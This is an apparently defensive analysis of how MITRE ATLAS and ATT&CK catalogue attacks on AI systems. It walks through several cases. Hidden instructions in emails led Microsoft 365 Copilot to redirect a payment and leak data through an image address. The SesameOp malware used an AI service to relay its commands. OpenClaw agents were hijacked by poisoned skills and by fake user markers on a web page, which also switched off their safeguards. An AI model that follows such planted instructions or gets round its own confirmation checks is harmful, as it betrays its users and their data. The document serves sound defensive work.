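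Some labels are also hard to reconcile with the text beside them. MITRE labels Deepfake-Assisted Phishing as feasible, the lowest level, yet its description cites a series of actual frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. MITRE labels a closely related technique, Generate Deepfakes, as realized, so it is hard to explain the lower label by arguing that the frauds deceived people and not AI systems. Maturity labels are best used for a first sorting of techniques, and they don't measure how likely or how harmful an attack would be for a particular company.

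### The 16 tactics compared

The table gives the tactics in the order of the ATLAS matrix. The right-hand column summarises MITRE's definitions.

| ATLAS tactic | Linked ATT&CK tactic | What the attacker wants, according to ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance (TA0043) | Information about the AI system, including the victim's AI research |
| Resource Development | Resource Development (TA0042) | Models, data, infrastructure, accounts or capabilities to use in an attack |
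| Initial Access | Initial Access (TA0001) | Access to the AI system, which may be a network, a phone or a sensor |
| AI Model Access | None | Some level of access to the model itself |
| Execution | Execution (TA0002) | To run malicious code embedded in AI artifacts or software |
| Persistence | Persistence (TA0003) | A lasting foothold through AI artifacts or software |
| Privilege Escalation | Privilege Escalation (TA0004) | Higher-level permissions |
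| Defense Evasion | Stealth (TA0005) | To avoid detection by AI-enabled security software |
| Credential Access | Credential Access (TA0006) | Account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Discovery (TA0007) | Knowledge of the AI environment |
| Lateral Movement | Lateral Movement (TA0008) | To move through the AI environment |
| Collection | Collection (TA0009) | AI artifacts and related information |
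| AI Attack Staging | None | To tailor the attack to the target |
| Command and Control | Command and Control (TA0011) | To control compromised AI systems |
| Exfiltration | Exfiltration (TA0010) | To steal AI artifacts or information about the AI system |
| Impact | Impact (TA0040) | To manipulate, interrupt, destroy or erode confidence in AI systems and data |

An *AI artifact* is anything from which people build or run an AI system, such as a model, a dataset or a configuration file.

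Privilege Escalation and Credential Access have general definitions that would fit any computer system, so a team can merge these columns with ATT&CK's with little thought. Reconnaissance, Discovery and Lateral Movement have the same goals as in ATT&CK but apply to a different environment. For Lateral Movement, MITRE names model registries, retrieval databases and training pipelines as places an attacker might go next. It adds that agents are valuable targets because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user's account.

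Persistence covers more in ATLAS than in ATT&CK. In ATT&CK, it usually means leaving behind something that restores access after a restart or a password change, such as a new account or a program that starts automatically. ATLAS keeps this idea and adds poisoned training data, altered models, and RAG Poisoning, which is planting malicious content in documents that a retrieval store will index. ATLAS therefore treats a poisoned passage as a foothold, which fits better than classifying it under ATT&CK's Data Manipulation, an Impact technique.

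The attacker who plants the passage may never have had an account, and the usual responses to an intrusion, such as resetting passwords and rebuilding the server, won't remove it. MITRE notes that a trained model can keep the behaviour even after the poisoned training data is deleted, so the owner may have to return to an earlier version of the model or train it again. If a merged coverage map lists only "Persistence: covered", that entry could be based entirely on detections for new accounts and start-up programs.

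The Impact tactic in ATLAS is broader than the one in ATT&CK. It covers financial, reputational and societal harm outside the attacked system, harm to individual users, and theft of intellectual property. When somebody copies a company's model by querying it many times, ATLAS treats the copying as an Exfiltration technique and the resulting loss as an Impact technique. ATT&CK would normally record the theft only once. Counts of Impact techniques are therefore not directly comparable between the two frameworks.

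MITRE has added techniques to several tactics that don't fit those tactics' own definitions. It defines Exfiltration as stealing AI artifacts or information about the AI system, but the tactic's technique for agents covers any sensitive data that an agent can put in an email or document, including customer records unrelated to AI. MITRE defines Execution as running the attacker's code, but also lists prompt injection there, which may not need any code.

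ATLAS's definition of the Command and Control tactic refers to compromised AI systems, but one of the tactic's newest techniques, AI Service Web Interface, involves an ordinary infected computer. Malware on the computer opens a public AI assistant in a hidden browser and asks it to fetch a page that the attacker controls. The assistant's answer contains the attacker's commands, and the traffic appears to go only to a well-known AI service. An attacker could use this technique against a company that has no AI systems of its own.

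These mismatches probably arose as ATLAS grew, since most of the tactic definitions date from when it had far fewer entries. In practice, a tactic's list of techniques shows what the tactic covers better than its definition does.

### The two tactics that exist only in ATLAS

*AI Model Access* covers how the attacker gets to the model. MITRE separates it from Initial Access because an attacker may break into a company's network without reaching any model, or use a public chatbot without breaking into anything. ATLAS has four techniques, which differ in how much the attacker can see. With Full AI Model Access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can study it offline. With AI Model Inference API Access, they can only send input and read the output. They may also reach a model indirectly, through a product that uses one internally. The fourth is access to the physical environment. For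 example, an attacker can influence a model that analyses camera images without touching a computer, by changing what the camera records.

Defenders can do less with this tactic than with most. MITRE describes the inference technique as legitimate access, so an attacker who uses it looks like any other customer, and a detection for it on a public chatbot would trigger on every visit. The tactic is useful mainly in planning, because an attacker's level of access determines which later techniques are possible. A company that publishes its model's parameters has given everyone full access and should assume that attackers will prepare offline.

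The preparation itself is *AI Attack Staging*, in which the attacker uses knowledge of the target, and access to it, to tailor the attack. An attack on an AI-based malware detector shows the usual steps:

1. The attacker sends many files to the detector and keeps a record of its verdicts.
2. They train a model of their own on those verdicts, which produces an approximate copy (Train Proxy via Replication).
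3. They alter a malicious file until the copy accepts it. They can do this efficiently because they can see inside the copy (White-Box Optimization).
4. They expect the altered file to fool the original detector too (Black-Box Transfer), and may test it with a few queries (Verify Attack).
5. They use the file in the real attack.

Training the copy and altering the file both happen on the attacker's own machines, where the victim has no logs. MITRE acknowledges that such offline techniques are difficult to mitigate. The victim could notice the large number of queries at the start and could make them less informative by returning only a verdict instead of a precise score.

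ATT&CK's nearest equivalent to AI Attack Staging is Resource Development, which also takes place largely out of the victim's sight. MITRE doesn't divide techniques between the two very consistently. Craft Adversarial Data, which includes the file-altering step above, is under AI Attack Staging and is labeled predictive AI. Writing a prompt injection is the same kind of preparation for a language model, but MITRE puts LLM Prompt Crafting under Resource Development, along with writing a document that a retrieval store is likely to return. A team whose only AI system is the IT assistant would find much of the relevant preparation in a tactic it already knows from ATT&CK. It would still need AI Attack Staging for tampering with models, which ATLAS lists both there and under Persistence.

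The AI Attack Staging tactic may have a new name. Elzer and colleagues, whose decoy servers ran until 20 September 2026, call it "AI Attack Adaptation", while their names for the other 15 tactics match the July file. They also define it more widely, to include attacks that use AI as well as attacks on AI systems. The wider definition would fit the tactic's current contents better, because it already includes Generate Deepfakes and Generate Malicious Commands, which an attacker can use against targets that have no AI.

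The July file still has the old name and definition, and so does *AI Attack Staging*, the corresponding page in D3FEND, a separate MITRE catalogue of defensive measures. MITRE most likely renamed the tactic in August or September. It had already changed the name once, from "ML Attack Staging" to "AI Attack Staging". The tactic's identifier in the July file is AML.TA0001, and a team that stores identifiers next to names will have less trouble if the name has changed again.

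### How the split of Defense Evasion affects a merged map

Storing the identifier does not help with Defense Evasion, because when MITRE split this ATT&CK tactic in April 2026, it gave the old identifier, TA0005, to one of the two successors. *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), an article by the security company Positive Technologies, describes both. Stealth (TA0005) covers attackers who hide or blend in with normal activity, so that security tools keep running but detect nothing. Defense Impairment (TA0112) covers attackers who interfere with the defences, for example by switching off a security program, deleting logs or weakening multi-factor authentication. MITRE divided the techniques by the attacker's intent, and some belong to both tactics.

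ATLAS did not adopt ATT&CK's split of the Defense Evasion tactic. Three months after the split, the July ATLAS file still has a single Defense Evasion tactic that links to TA0005. The problem is easy to miss because the link works, but it leads to an ATT&CK tactic that covers only half of what Defense Evasion used to cover.

The ATLAS column has at least 15 techniques and sub-techniques, and not all of them would fit under Stealth. Some would, such as LLM Prompt Obfuscation, in which the attacker hides instructions from human readers and filters (for instance, by making the text the same colour as the page), and Masquerading, in which a malicious file has a trustworthy name. Modify AI Agent Configuration includes switching off the setting that makes an agent ask a person before it does something harmful, which is much closer to disabling a security program. In Manipulate User LLM Chat History,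 the attacker deletes or edits messages to hide what they did, much as an intruder deletes logs.

Suppose a team assesses these four techniques and has detections for obfuscation and masquerading only. Its result depends on how it merges the matrices:

| ATT&CK tactic | Merged by identifier | Sorted by the attacker's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 2 of 4 detected | 2 of 2 detected |
| Defense Impairment | No AI techniques | 0 of 2 detected |

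The team's detections are the same in both columns, but merging by identifier makes the team's protection against hidden attacks look worse than it is. The more serious error is in the second row, where the map has no AI techniques and so shows no gap. A manager could conclude that attackers don't interfere with the safeguards around an agent, when the team has no way of noticing if they do.

Merging by name instead leaves the ATLAS Defense Evasion column without a match, because no ATT&CK tactic has that name any more. The merged map then has 18 columns instead of 17, and evasion techniques for AI systems are in a different column from those for everything else. Older software may have the same problem within ATT&CK alone. MITRE's *August 2026 Enterprise Updates* (2026), a file for colouring in the matrix, already uses "stealth" as a tactic name, and a tool that looks for the former name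 would find nothing under it. Before the release, D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* warned that many detection tools, playbooks and reports would need adjusting. D3 Security has a commercial interest because it sells security automation, but the warning is correct for anything that stores tactic names or identifiers.

Coverage figures for TA0005 are also harder to compare over time, because a figure from 2025 describes all of Defense Evasion, while one from late 2026 describes only Stealth. The figure may rise or fall even if nobody has changed any detections.

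The repair is small because few techniques are involved. Some ATLAS entries, such as Masquerading, Impersonation and Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion, link to a specific ATT&CK technique. For these, the team can look up where ATT&CK now puts the counterpart and use the same tactic. For the others, it has to read the descriptions and decide whether the attacker is hiding or interfering with a defence. A jailbreak is hard to classify because talking a model out of its restrictions overcomes a defence, but the surrounding software may keep running and record an apparently normal conversation. Listing it under both tactics is defensible, since ATT&CK does the same with some of its techniques. The team should also keep the original ATLAS tactic in a separate field so that it can redo the merge when MITRE updates the link between the frameworks.

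## Which framework should an AI-related technique be recorded in?

A team that merges the columns of ATT&CK and ATLAS still has to decide which catalogue to use for a particular technique. The rough rule used to be ATT&CK for attacks on ordinary IT and ATLAS for attacks on AI, with exceptions such as the deepfake frauds in ATLAS and LLMjacking in ATT&CK. Then in October 2026 MITRE added prompt injection to ATT&CK, although ATLAS had seemed the obvious place for it. A team without a filing rule may now record the same attack in both catalogues and count it twice, or leave it out of both because each analyst expects to find it in the other.

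### Aid, target or route

People use "AI attack" for three different situations. In one, the attacker uses AI as an *aid*, for example by having a chatbot research a company and write a phishing email. The victim doesn't need to own any AI, and most of the attack looks the same as it would have without the chatbot. ATT&CK describes attackers' actions rather than their tools, and Positive Technologies points out that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but doesn't change the actions themselves. The AI developer Anthropic used ATT&CK to describe what 832 banned accounts had done with its models, and found activity under all 14 tactics then in use.

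The AI component may instead be the *target*, meaning the attack damages the component itself. The attacker copies the model, corrupts its training data or runs queries at the owner's expense.

An AI component is the *route* when an attacker uses it to reach something else, such as the customer records that the IT assistant can look up. The attack may leave the assistant unchanged, including its model and credentials.

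Each situation calls for different defences. Spam filters and staff training are as relevant to AI-written phishing as to the ordinary kind. Strict access rules for the model registry help protect a model that is the target. If an agent could become a route for an attack, limiting what it can read and send will probably help most.

Many attacks combine these situations. Somebody could ask a chatbot to write a convincing support ticket, hide an instruction in it and wait for the IT assistant to send out a file. AI is the aid at the start and the route at the end, so the labels work better for single steps than for whole incidents. They also depend on whose systems the team is assessing. If a thief breaks into a company's cloud account and uses its model to write phishing emails to people elsewhere, a team assessing the company's systems would label the model a target, while a team assessing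 the recipients' systems would label it the attacker's aid.

### AI techniques in ATT&CK versions 19 and 20

Version 19, from April 2026, treated AI mainly as an aid to attackers. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026), the entry for technique T1682 under the Reconnaissance tactic, covers attackers who use a public AI service to gather and summarise information about a target. This could include who works there, which technology the organisation uses or embarrassing details that could be used for extortion. MITRE reports that APT42, an Iranian espionage group, used language models to find official email addresses and research potential business partners. Its other example is Kimsuky, a North Korean group that used them to pick out think tanks, government organisations and experts for phishing.

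T1682 partly breaks the principle of recording actions and not tools, because an attacker who found the same facts by searching the web directly would fall under a different technique, Search Open Websites/Domains. MITRE acknowledges that much of T1682 happens where the target can't see it, and suggests that defenders look for related stages such as Initial Access. Few teams will therefore be able to build a detection for T1682, but the entry is still useful for describing a group in an intelligence report.

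Another new technique, Generate Content (T1683), covers making material such as phishing messages, forged documents and fake voice recordings. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, attackers may produce this content by hand, buy it or generate it with AI, so a record of T1683 alone doesn't show that the attacker used AI. The technique has one sub-technique for written material and another for audio and video. The second overlaps with Generate Deepfakes in ATLAS, so a fraudulent call with a cloned voice fits both catalogues even if the victim has no AI system.

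Version 19 also had a technique for hiding content with invisible Unicode characters. Its description gives the example of attackers using them to conceal prompt injections in emails and documents. Prompt injection therefore appeared in ATT&CK about six months before it had its own entry.

MITRE describes version 20 as adding both "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" to the Enterprise part of ATT&CK. The release also added a campaign in which attackers used AI to help them breach Mexican government infrastructure. Rees marks nine additions in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a copy of the new matrix made for students. This matches the increase in MITRE's totals since version 19, which was five techniques and four sub-techniques. Two of the nine are Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and Direct Prompt Injection (T1699), both under Execution.

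The Japanese news article *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) also reports that ATT&CK has added data exfiltration by AI agents. This is a clear case of AI as a route, and it is the step that many companies with agents fear most. Rees and 三村 are secondary sources, so a team should take identifiers and definitions from MITRE's own entries before building detections on them.

### Prompt injection in the two catalogues

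MITRE files prompt injection under Execution in both catalogues but divides it differently.

| What happens | ATLAS | ATT&CK version 20 |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker plants instructions where an AI component will read them | AML.T0093, Initial Access and Persistence | No entry of its own under either tactic |
| A model follows instructions that the attacker typed as a user | AML.T0051.000, Execution | T1699, Execution |
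| A model follows instructions in content from another source | AML.T0051.001, Execution | T1698, Execution |
| A user action or event sets off the instructions | AML.T0051.002, Execution | No separate entry under Execution |

MITRE ATLAS treats prompt injection as a single technique, LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), with three sub-techniques. *Direct* covers typed instructions, and *Indirect* covers instructions in content that the model reads. *Triggered* covers instructions that take effect after a user action or an event in the victim's environment, such as the arrival of a new ticket that starts an agent working.

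An analyst who uses only ATT&CK would probably record a triggered injection as T1698, since the instructions still arrive in content the model reads. The record would omit the trigger, which the defender may be able to change. For instance, a company could stop its agent from starting automatically on tickets from unknown senders.

Execution is a defensible choice because the model carries out the attacker's instructions, much as a computer runs a script. But the ATLAS description, as reproduced in insidejob, an independent copy of the catalogue, also calls prompt injection a possible "initial access vector" to the model. The hidden sentence may well be what first gives an outsider without an account any influence inside the company.

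ATLAS handles this by treating prompt planting as a separate technique. MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application*, the entry for AML.T0093, applies to any public-facing application that accepts text. It lists email, shared documents and service desks, and also covers instructions in images that software converts to text, such as a scanned invoice. PromptRiskDB, another copy of ATLAS, lists the technique under both Initial Access and Persistence. Persistence fits because, as MITRE notes, a planted prompt can stay in a system for a long time and affect several users and AI tools.

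Separating the planting from the injection gives a defender two chances to notice the attack. The ticketing system records the ticket's arrival, but only the AI application can record what the model later read and did.

ATT&CK is less useful for recording how a prompt was planted. None of the 11 Initial Access techniques or 22 Persistence techniques in Rees's copy of version 20 specifically covers planted prompts. Phishing is the nearest match when the text arrives by email, but phishing normally depends on deceiving a person, and no employee has to open this message. A team that uses only ATT&CK may therefore record an attack path that starts at Execution and omits how the instructions got in.

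### Three filing rules and one email

Suppose a hidden instruction has already reached the IT assistant, and the assistant uses its own email tool to send a confidential file to an outside address. Security companies and independent projects have recorded attacks like this in at least three ways.

Some practitioners record AI-related techniques in ATT&CK alone. In April 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) advised teams to map indirect prompt injection to four ATT&CK techniques: Phishing, Command and Scripting Interpreter, Obfuscated Files or Information, and Data from Cloud Storage. These can describe a message arriving, commands running, text being hidden and files being read, but none is an Exfiltration technique, so the email that delivers the file to the attacker is missing. A team could add Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, an older ATT&CK technique that includes email, but that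 entry would describe only how the file left, not the agent's part in sending it.

A poor match can also lead to the wrong detection. Security Arsenal (2026) published a detection rule for agents hijacked by prompt injection. The rule cites ATLAS's prompt injection technique as a reference but is tagged with ATT&CK's Execution tactic and Command and Scripting Interpreter technique. It detects agent software starting a command shell, a script engine or a data-transfer program on Windows. This may catch an agent that an attacker has persuaded to run commands, but it could easily miss an assistant that sends a file through an ordinary email tool, which need not start any of those programs. The rule would still count on a coverage map towards the technique that was supposed to represent prompt injection.

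Version 20 makes the ATT&CK-only approach much better, because a team can now record the injection as T1698 and the email under the new exfiltration technique. ATT&CK still has no specific entry for the planted ticket.

Another approach is to use ATLAS for steps that are specific to AI and ATT&CK for the rest. Cohesity's *AI Prompt Injection* follows the ATLAS part of this approach, mapping prompt injection attacks to the techniques for injection and planting and to AML.T0061, which covers prompts that make a model copy them into its output. ATLAS itself points towards the same division. Its technique for theft by conventional means, which PromptRiskDB's *Exfiltration via Cyber Means* reproduces, refers readers to ATT&CK's Exfiltration tactic. The allied agencies' advice to use ATT&CK before introducing agents and ATLAS when deploying them also fits this approach.

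ATLAS has an almost exact match for the email. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, the entry for AML.T0086, lists sending emails as one way to steal data through an agent's tools, and insidejob's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* gives the technique's maturity as "realized".

Analysts can disagree about what counts as "specific to AI". An analyst who works on agents would choose AML.T0086, while someone on the email team who sees an attachment leaving through the company's mail server might reasonably choose the older ATT&CK technique. If the email team has a filter that blocks confidential attachments and records it only under ATT&CK, AML.T0086 will look uncovered even though the filter would stop the file. A real gap can also go unnoticed when each team assumes the other is responsible and neither checks. Version 20 has made the rule harder to apply, because ATT&CK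 now has AI-specific techniques.

The remaining approach is to record the step in both catalogues. Gurple's *Prompt Injection*, an entry in an independent catalogue of attacks on generative AI, lists ATLAS's prompt injection technique next to ATT&CK's entire Execution tactic. A reference to a whole tactic can't show which detection belongs to which attack. Version 20 allows more specific pairings, but they risk counting the same step twice.

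Suppose a team has ten distinct attacker actions in scope and can detect six of them, or 60%. If it lists the email in both catalogues, it has eleven rows. Its measured coverage then rises to 64% if it can detect the email and falls to 55% if it can't, although its defences haven't changed. Incident statistics have a similar problem, because one stolen file can appear as two uses of exfiltration.

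Two records don't always mean double counting. The assistant had to obtain the file before it could send it, and ATLAS has a separate Collection technique for obtaining it, AML.T0085. MITRE's *Data from AI Services* notes that agents may have access to tools and data that users can't reach directly. A team could detect or block fetching and sending separately, so each should have its own row. AML.T0086 and ATT&CK's new exfiltration technique describe the same action in this case, so they should share a row.

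| Filing rule | Where the email goes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK alone, before version 20 | Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, or nowhere | The agent's part in the theft is missing |
| ATT&CK alone, since version 20 | The new technique for exfiltration by AI agents | One record of the email, but no specific entry for the planted ticket |
| ATLAS for AI-specific steps, ATT&CK for the rest | AML.T0086 or an ATT&CK technique, depending on the analyst | A control may look missing, or both teams may overlook the step |
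| Both catalogues, in separate rows | AML.T0086 and an ATT&CK technique | The team counts one action twice |
| Both catalogues, in one row | AML.T0086, with an ATT&CK cross-reference | The team counts the action once |

### A rule that counts each action once

A team can avoid most of these problems by counting the attacker's actions and treating catalogue entries as labels for them:

1. Describe each action in plain words, in its own row, before opening either catalogue. "The assistant emails a confidential file to an outside address" is enough.
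2. Decide which logs would show that the action was part of an attack. If the team would need the AI component's own records, such as prompts, retrieved passages or tool calls, take the main identifier from ATLAS. If ordinary logs would be enough, take it from ATT&CK.
3. If that catalogue has no suitable entry, take the main identifier from the other one.
4. Add the closest entry from the second catalogue as a cross-reference, or write "none". Leave cross-references out of the count.

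In the email example, the mail server's log may show only that the assistant's account sent a message with an attachment, which it might do many times a day. The team would need the prompt and the tool call to see that a stranger's ticket caused the assistant to send it. AML.T0086 is therefore the main identifier, and ATT&CK's new technique is the cross-reference. The email team's attachment filter belongs in the same row because it would stop the same action.

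AI-written phishing goes under ATT&CK because the recipient's company would investigate it with ordinary email logs. Malware that gets its commands through a public AI assistant also goes there, even though ATLAS has an entry for it, because the evidence is on the infected computer and its network. The third step applies to the planted ticket because its text is visible in the ticketing system, which points to ATT&CK, but only ATLAS has a specific entry for it.

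A simpler rule would be to use ATT&CK whenever it has a suitable entry, which is how MITRE handled containers. That would suit a team whose tools accept only ATT&CK identifiers. However, the main identifier would change whenever ATT&CK added an entry for a technique previously found only in ATLAS. A team following this rule would have had to move its prompt injection records in October 2026, and its figures from before and after the move would be hard to compare. With the rule based on logs, the main identifier stays the same and only the cross-reference changes, from "none" to T1698. Rows that depend on the third step can still move, but there should be fewer of them.

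The main drawback is upkeep. The July 2026 ATLAS file predates T1698 and T1699, so a team that works from it has to add those links by hand. The team also has to check the cross-references when either catalogue changes, and ATLAS changes monthly. Analysts will sometimes disagree about which logs would be enough, so they need to write down their reasons or the next analyst may decide differently. Reporting also becomes more awkward, because a dashboard that reads only ATT&CK identifiers will omit every row whose main identifier is from ATLAS. Exporting the cross-references as well fixes this, except for rows marked "none".

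This may be more work than it is worth for a company with a single assistant and few tools. Such a company could use ATT&CK version 20 for everything and add a short list of ATLAS techniques that have no close equivalent in ATT&CK, starting with AML.T0093. This would record less detail about the AI component, but a small team is more likely to keep the list up to date.

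## What do recorded attacks on enterprise AI systems look like, tactic by tactic?

Published attacks on AI systems vary widely in how much of the attack concerns AI. Two of the five cases here were real attacks, the SesameOp espionage intrusion and the compromise of the LiteLLM software package. Conventional logs could have shown most of what happened in both. Researchers carried out the other three cases, which were two attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot and a group of attacks on the OpenClaw agent. Much of what the researchers did would have been recognisable only from the AI component's own records.

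The tables have one row for each action in the victim's systems and omit the attacker's preparation. The catalogue column follows the log-based filing rule, so "ATLAS" mostly marks actions that only the AI component's own records would show to be part of an attack. Ordinary records are cloud, identity, network, email and computer logs.

### Two emails to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's email and documents. Researchers at Zenity showed that an outsider could use it to redirect a payment. Copilot indexes every email an inbox receives, even if the recipient never opens it, so anyone who knows an employee's address can put text into its retrieval store.

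MITRE divides the exercise into 14 steps, and the first six are preparation. The researchers used a separate copy of Copilot to work out which characters separate the parts of its prompt and what its search function is called. They then wrote an email that would turn up in a search for a particular supplier's bank details but listed a different account. In the email they hid instructions for Copilot to ignore all other sources and cite the email in its usual format. An employee who asked Copilot for the supplier's bank details would get the wrong account with a normal-looking reference. The last step, financial loss, is hypothetical because it depends on the employee making the transfer.

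EchoLeak used the same entry point, an email, to steal data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs researchers reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it that May. The email read like ordinary business text, which helped it get past Microsoft's prompt-injection filter. When an employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, Copilot gathered confidential material the employee could access and wrote it into the web address of an image. The employee's software fetched the image automatically. Microsoft restricts which sites can supply such images, so the researchers sent the request through a permitted Microsoft Teams address, which forwarded it to their server.

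Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* calls this a real-world exploit in the sense that it worked against a product in use, but it was a demonstration. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 but reports no evidence that anyone exploited it maliciously.

| Case | Action | Component | Tactic | Catalogue | Would ordinary records show it? |
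|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | An email with disguised instructions arrives | Mailbox | Initial Access | ATLAS | Partly: the message, not its purpose |
| Both | Copilot indexes the email | Retrieval store | Persistence | ATLAS | No |
| Both | A question brings up the email, and Copilot follows it | Model | Execution | ATLAS | No |
| Payment | Copilot limits its search to that email | Search tool | Privilege Escalation | ATLAS | No |
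| Payment | Copilot cites the email as a normal source | Model output | Defense Evasion | ATLAS | No |
| Payment | The employee pays the wrong account (hypothetical) | Payment system | Impact | ATT&CK | Yes: payment records |
| EchoLeak | Copilot gathers confidential data | Retrieval store | Collection | ATLAS | No: it looks like normal use |
| EchoLeak | Copilot writes the data into an image address | Model output | Exfiltration | ATLAS | No |
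| EchoLeak | The employee's software requests the image | Network | Exfiltration | ATT&CK | Partly: a request to a trusted Teams address |

The two attacks follow the same path up to the third action, and in both, an employee's later question activated the injection. Yet MITRE labels the injection "indirect" in the payment case and "triggered" in EchoLeak. A team that ranks sub-techniques by how often they appear in case studies would therefore count one attack pattern as two.

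### SesameOp, an AI service used as a relay

Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes malware of the same name that the company's incident responders found in July 2025, in a network where attackers had been present for several months. The attackers' aim was long-term espionage. The malware exchanged messages through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom assistants.

The malware contains a key to an OpenAI account and uses it to request the account's list of assistants. The attacker writes a word in each assistant's description field that means either "wait" or "a command is ready". If there is a command, the malware downloads it in encrypted form, deletes the message and the assistant, and runs the command on the infected computer. It then posts the encrypted output and creates a new assistant with a description indicating that a result is available. OpenAI disabled the account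 after a joint review with Microsoft found that it had made only limited API calls and had not used any models.

| Action | Component | Tactic | Catalogue | Would ordinary records show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden web pages on internal servers run commands | Web servers | Persistence | ATT&CK | Yes: web server and process logs |
| Microsoft developer tools load a malicious library | Windows computers | Stealth | ATT&CK | Yes: process logs |
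| The malware fetches commands from OpenAI and returns results | Network | Command and Control | ATT&CK | Yes: network log |
| The malware decrypts and runs the commands | Windows computers | Execution | ATT&CK | Partly: some of it runs only in memory |

MITRE's ATLAS case study covers only the third action. That is reasonable for a catalogue of AI techniques, but a team that used the case study as its attack path would miss the rest of the intrusion.

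To detect the network step, Microsoft published a search that counts each program's connections to OpenAI's API. Many companies have legitimate traffic to that API, so a connection alone is weak evidence of an attack, but a program with no reason to contact an AI service should stand out. The search will become less useful as more ordinary software adds AI features.

### The OpenClaw investigation

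OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can run commands, read web pages and use its owner's messaging accounts. Users extend it with *skills*, packages of instructions and code that other people share on a registry called ClawdHub. On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four OpenClaw incidents dated between 25 January and 3 February. All four were the work of researchers, not criminals.

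The first case is the closest to an attack because it involved strangers' live systems. A researcher used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find hundreds of exposed OpenClaw control panels. A misconfigured proxy let the researcher into panels even though they had a login switched on. The panel showed the agent's configuration file, which contained readable keys for Anthropic's models and tokens for messaging services. The researcher could also use the chat window to make the agent run commands as root, the account with full control of its container.

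In the second case, a researcher published a skill with a hidden prompt. When a user activated it, the agent asked for permission to run a command that contacted an address resembling ClawdHub's. The user approved, and the command harmlessly alerted the researcher's server and warned the user. MITRE's report mentions more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but the researcher had inflated that number with a script, so it isn't a count of victims. The agent in MITRE's step-by-step record is Anthropic's Claude Code, not OpenClaw, which suggests that a poisoned skill can affect more than one product.

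In the third case, the victim only had to click one link, and the researcher did not have to manipulate any model. The linked page made the victim's control panel send its access token to the researcher. A script then used the token to connect to the agent on the victim's computer, switch off its confirmation prompts and sandbox, and run a command outside the container.

In the last case, researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer put text on a web page that imitated the markers OpenClaw uses to separate a page's content from the user's messages. A user asked for a summary of the page. The agent treated the planted text as the user's approval, then downloaded and ran a script. The script added instructions to a file that OpenClaw loads into its system prompt. From then on, a greeting from the user was enough to make the agent collect tasks from the researchers' server and carry them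 out.

| Case | Action | Component | Tactic | Catalogue | Would ordinary records show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed panel | Researcher enters through a misconfigured proxy | Control panel | Initial Access | ATT&CK | Yes: web server log |
| Exposed panel | Researcher reads stored keys and tokens | Configuration file | Credential Access | ATT&CK | Yes: web server log |
| Exposed panel | Agent reveals its system prompt | Model | Discovery | ATLAS | No |
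| Exposed panel | Agent runs commands as root | Command tool | Privilege Escalation | ATLAS | Partly: the command, not who asked |
| Poisoned skill | User installs the skill | Agent tool | Initial Access | ATT&CK | Yes: download record |
| Poisoned skill | Agent follows the hidden prompt | Model | Execution | ATLAS | No |
| Poisoned skill | Agent runs a command the user approved | Command tool | Privilege Escalation | ATLAS | Partly: the command and the address |
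| One click | Web page runs a script | Browser | Execution | ATT&CK | Yes: web traffic log |
| One click | Control panel sends out its token | Control panel | Credential Access | ATT&CK | Yes: network log |
| One click | Script switches off the agent's safeguards | Agent configuration | Defense Evasion | ATLAS | No |
| One click | Script runs a command on the computer | Host computer | Execution | ATT&CK | Yes: process log |
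| Hijacked agent | Agent fetches the malicious page | Web tool | Initial Access | ATLAS | Partly: the address only |
| Hijacked agent | Agent follows the page's instructions | Model | Execution | ATLAS | No |
| Hijacked agent | Agent downloads and runs a script | Command tool | Execution | ATLAS | Partly: the command, not its cause |
| Hijacked agent | Script edits a file that feeds the system prompt | Agent configuration | Persistence | ATLAS | Partly: a file change |
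| Hijacked agent | Agent collects tasks from the researchers' server | Agent | Command and Control | ATLAS | Partly: repeated web requests |

MITRE broke each incident into steps, labeled each step with a technique and a tactic, and recorded which step led to the next. It then combined these sequences into one graph to look for repeated techniques. Of the 49 steps in the current case studies, 16 are preparation outside the victim's systems, and another 4 describe harm that the researchers could have caused but didn't.

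Tactics are assigned by the attacker's purpose, so the same technique can fall under different tactics. AI Agent Tool Invocation is listed under Privilege Escalation in two cases and Execution in a third, and changing the agent's configuration is Defense Evasion in one case and Persistence in another. MITRE probably mislabels the prompts typed into the exposed panel as indirect injection, since in its own description the researcher prompts the agent directly.

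#### Which techniques were chokepoints?

MITRE's report names three common techniques: prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026) went further when announcing the report in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, writing that the team had deduced "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". Prompt injection and tool invocation each appear in three of the four cases, and configuration changes in two, but a technique can be common without attackers relying on it. The one-click attack has no prompt injection, so a perfect defence against injection would not have affected it.

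The ability to run commands through the agent's software is a better candidate for a chokepoint, since all four attacks used it. This is easy to miss when counting labels, because MITRE records it as AI Agent Tool Invocation in three cases and as Command and Scripting Interpreter in the one-click case. Removing that ability, or confining it in a way the agent's own settings can't undo, would have limited all four attacks. The researcher in the exposed-panel case could still have read the stored keys, because that didn't require running a command.

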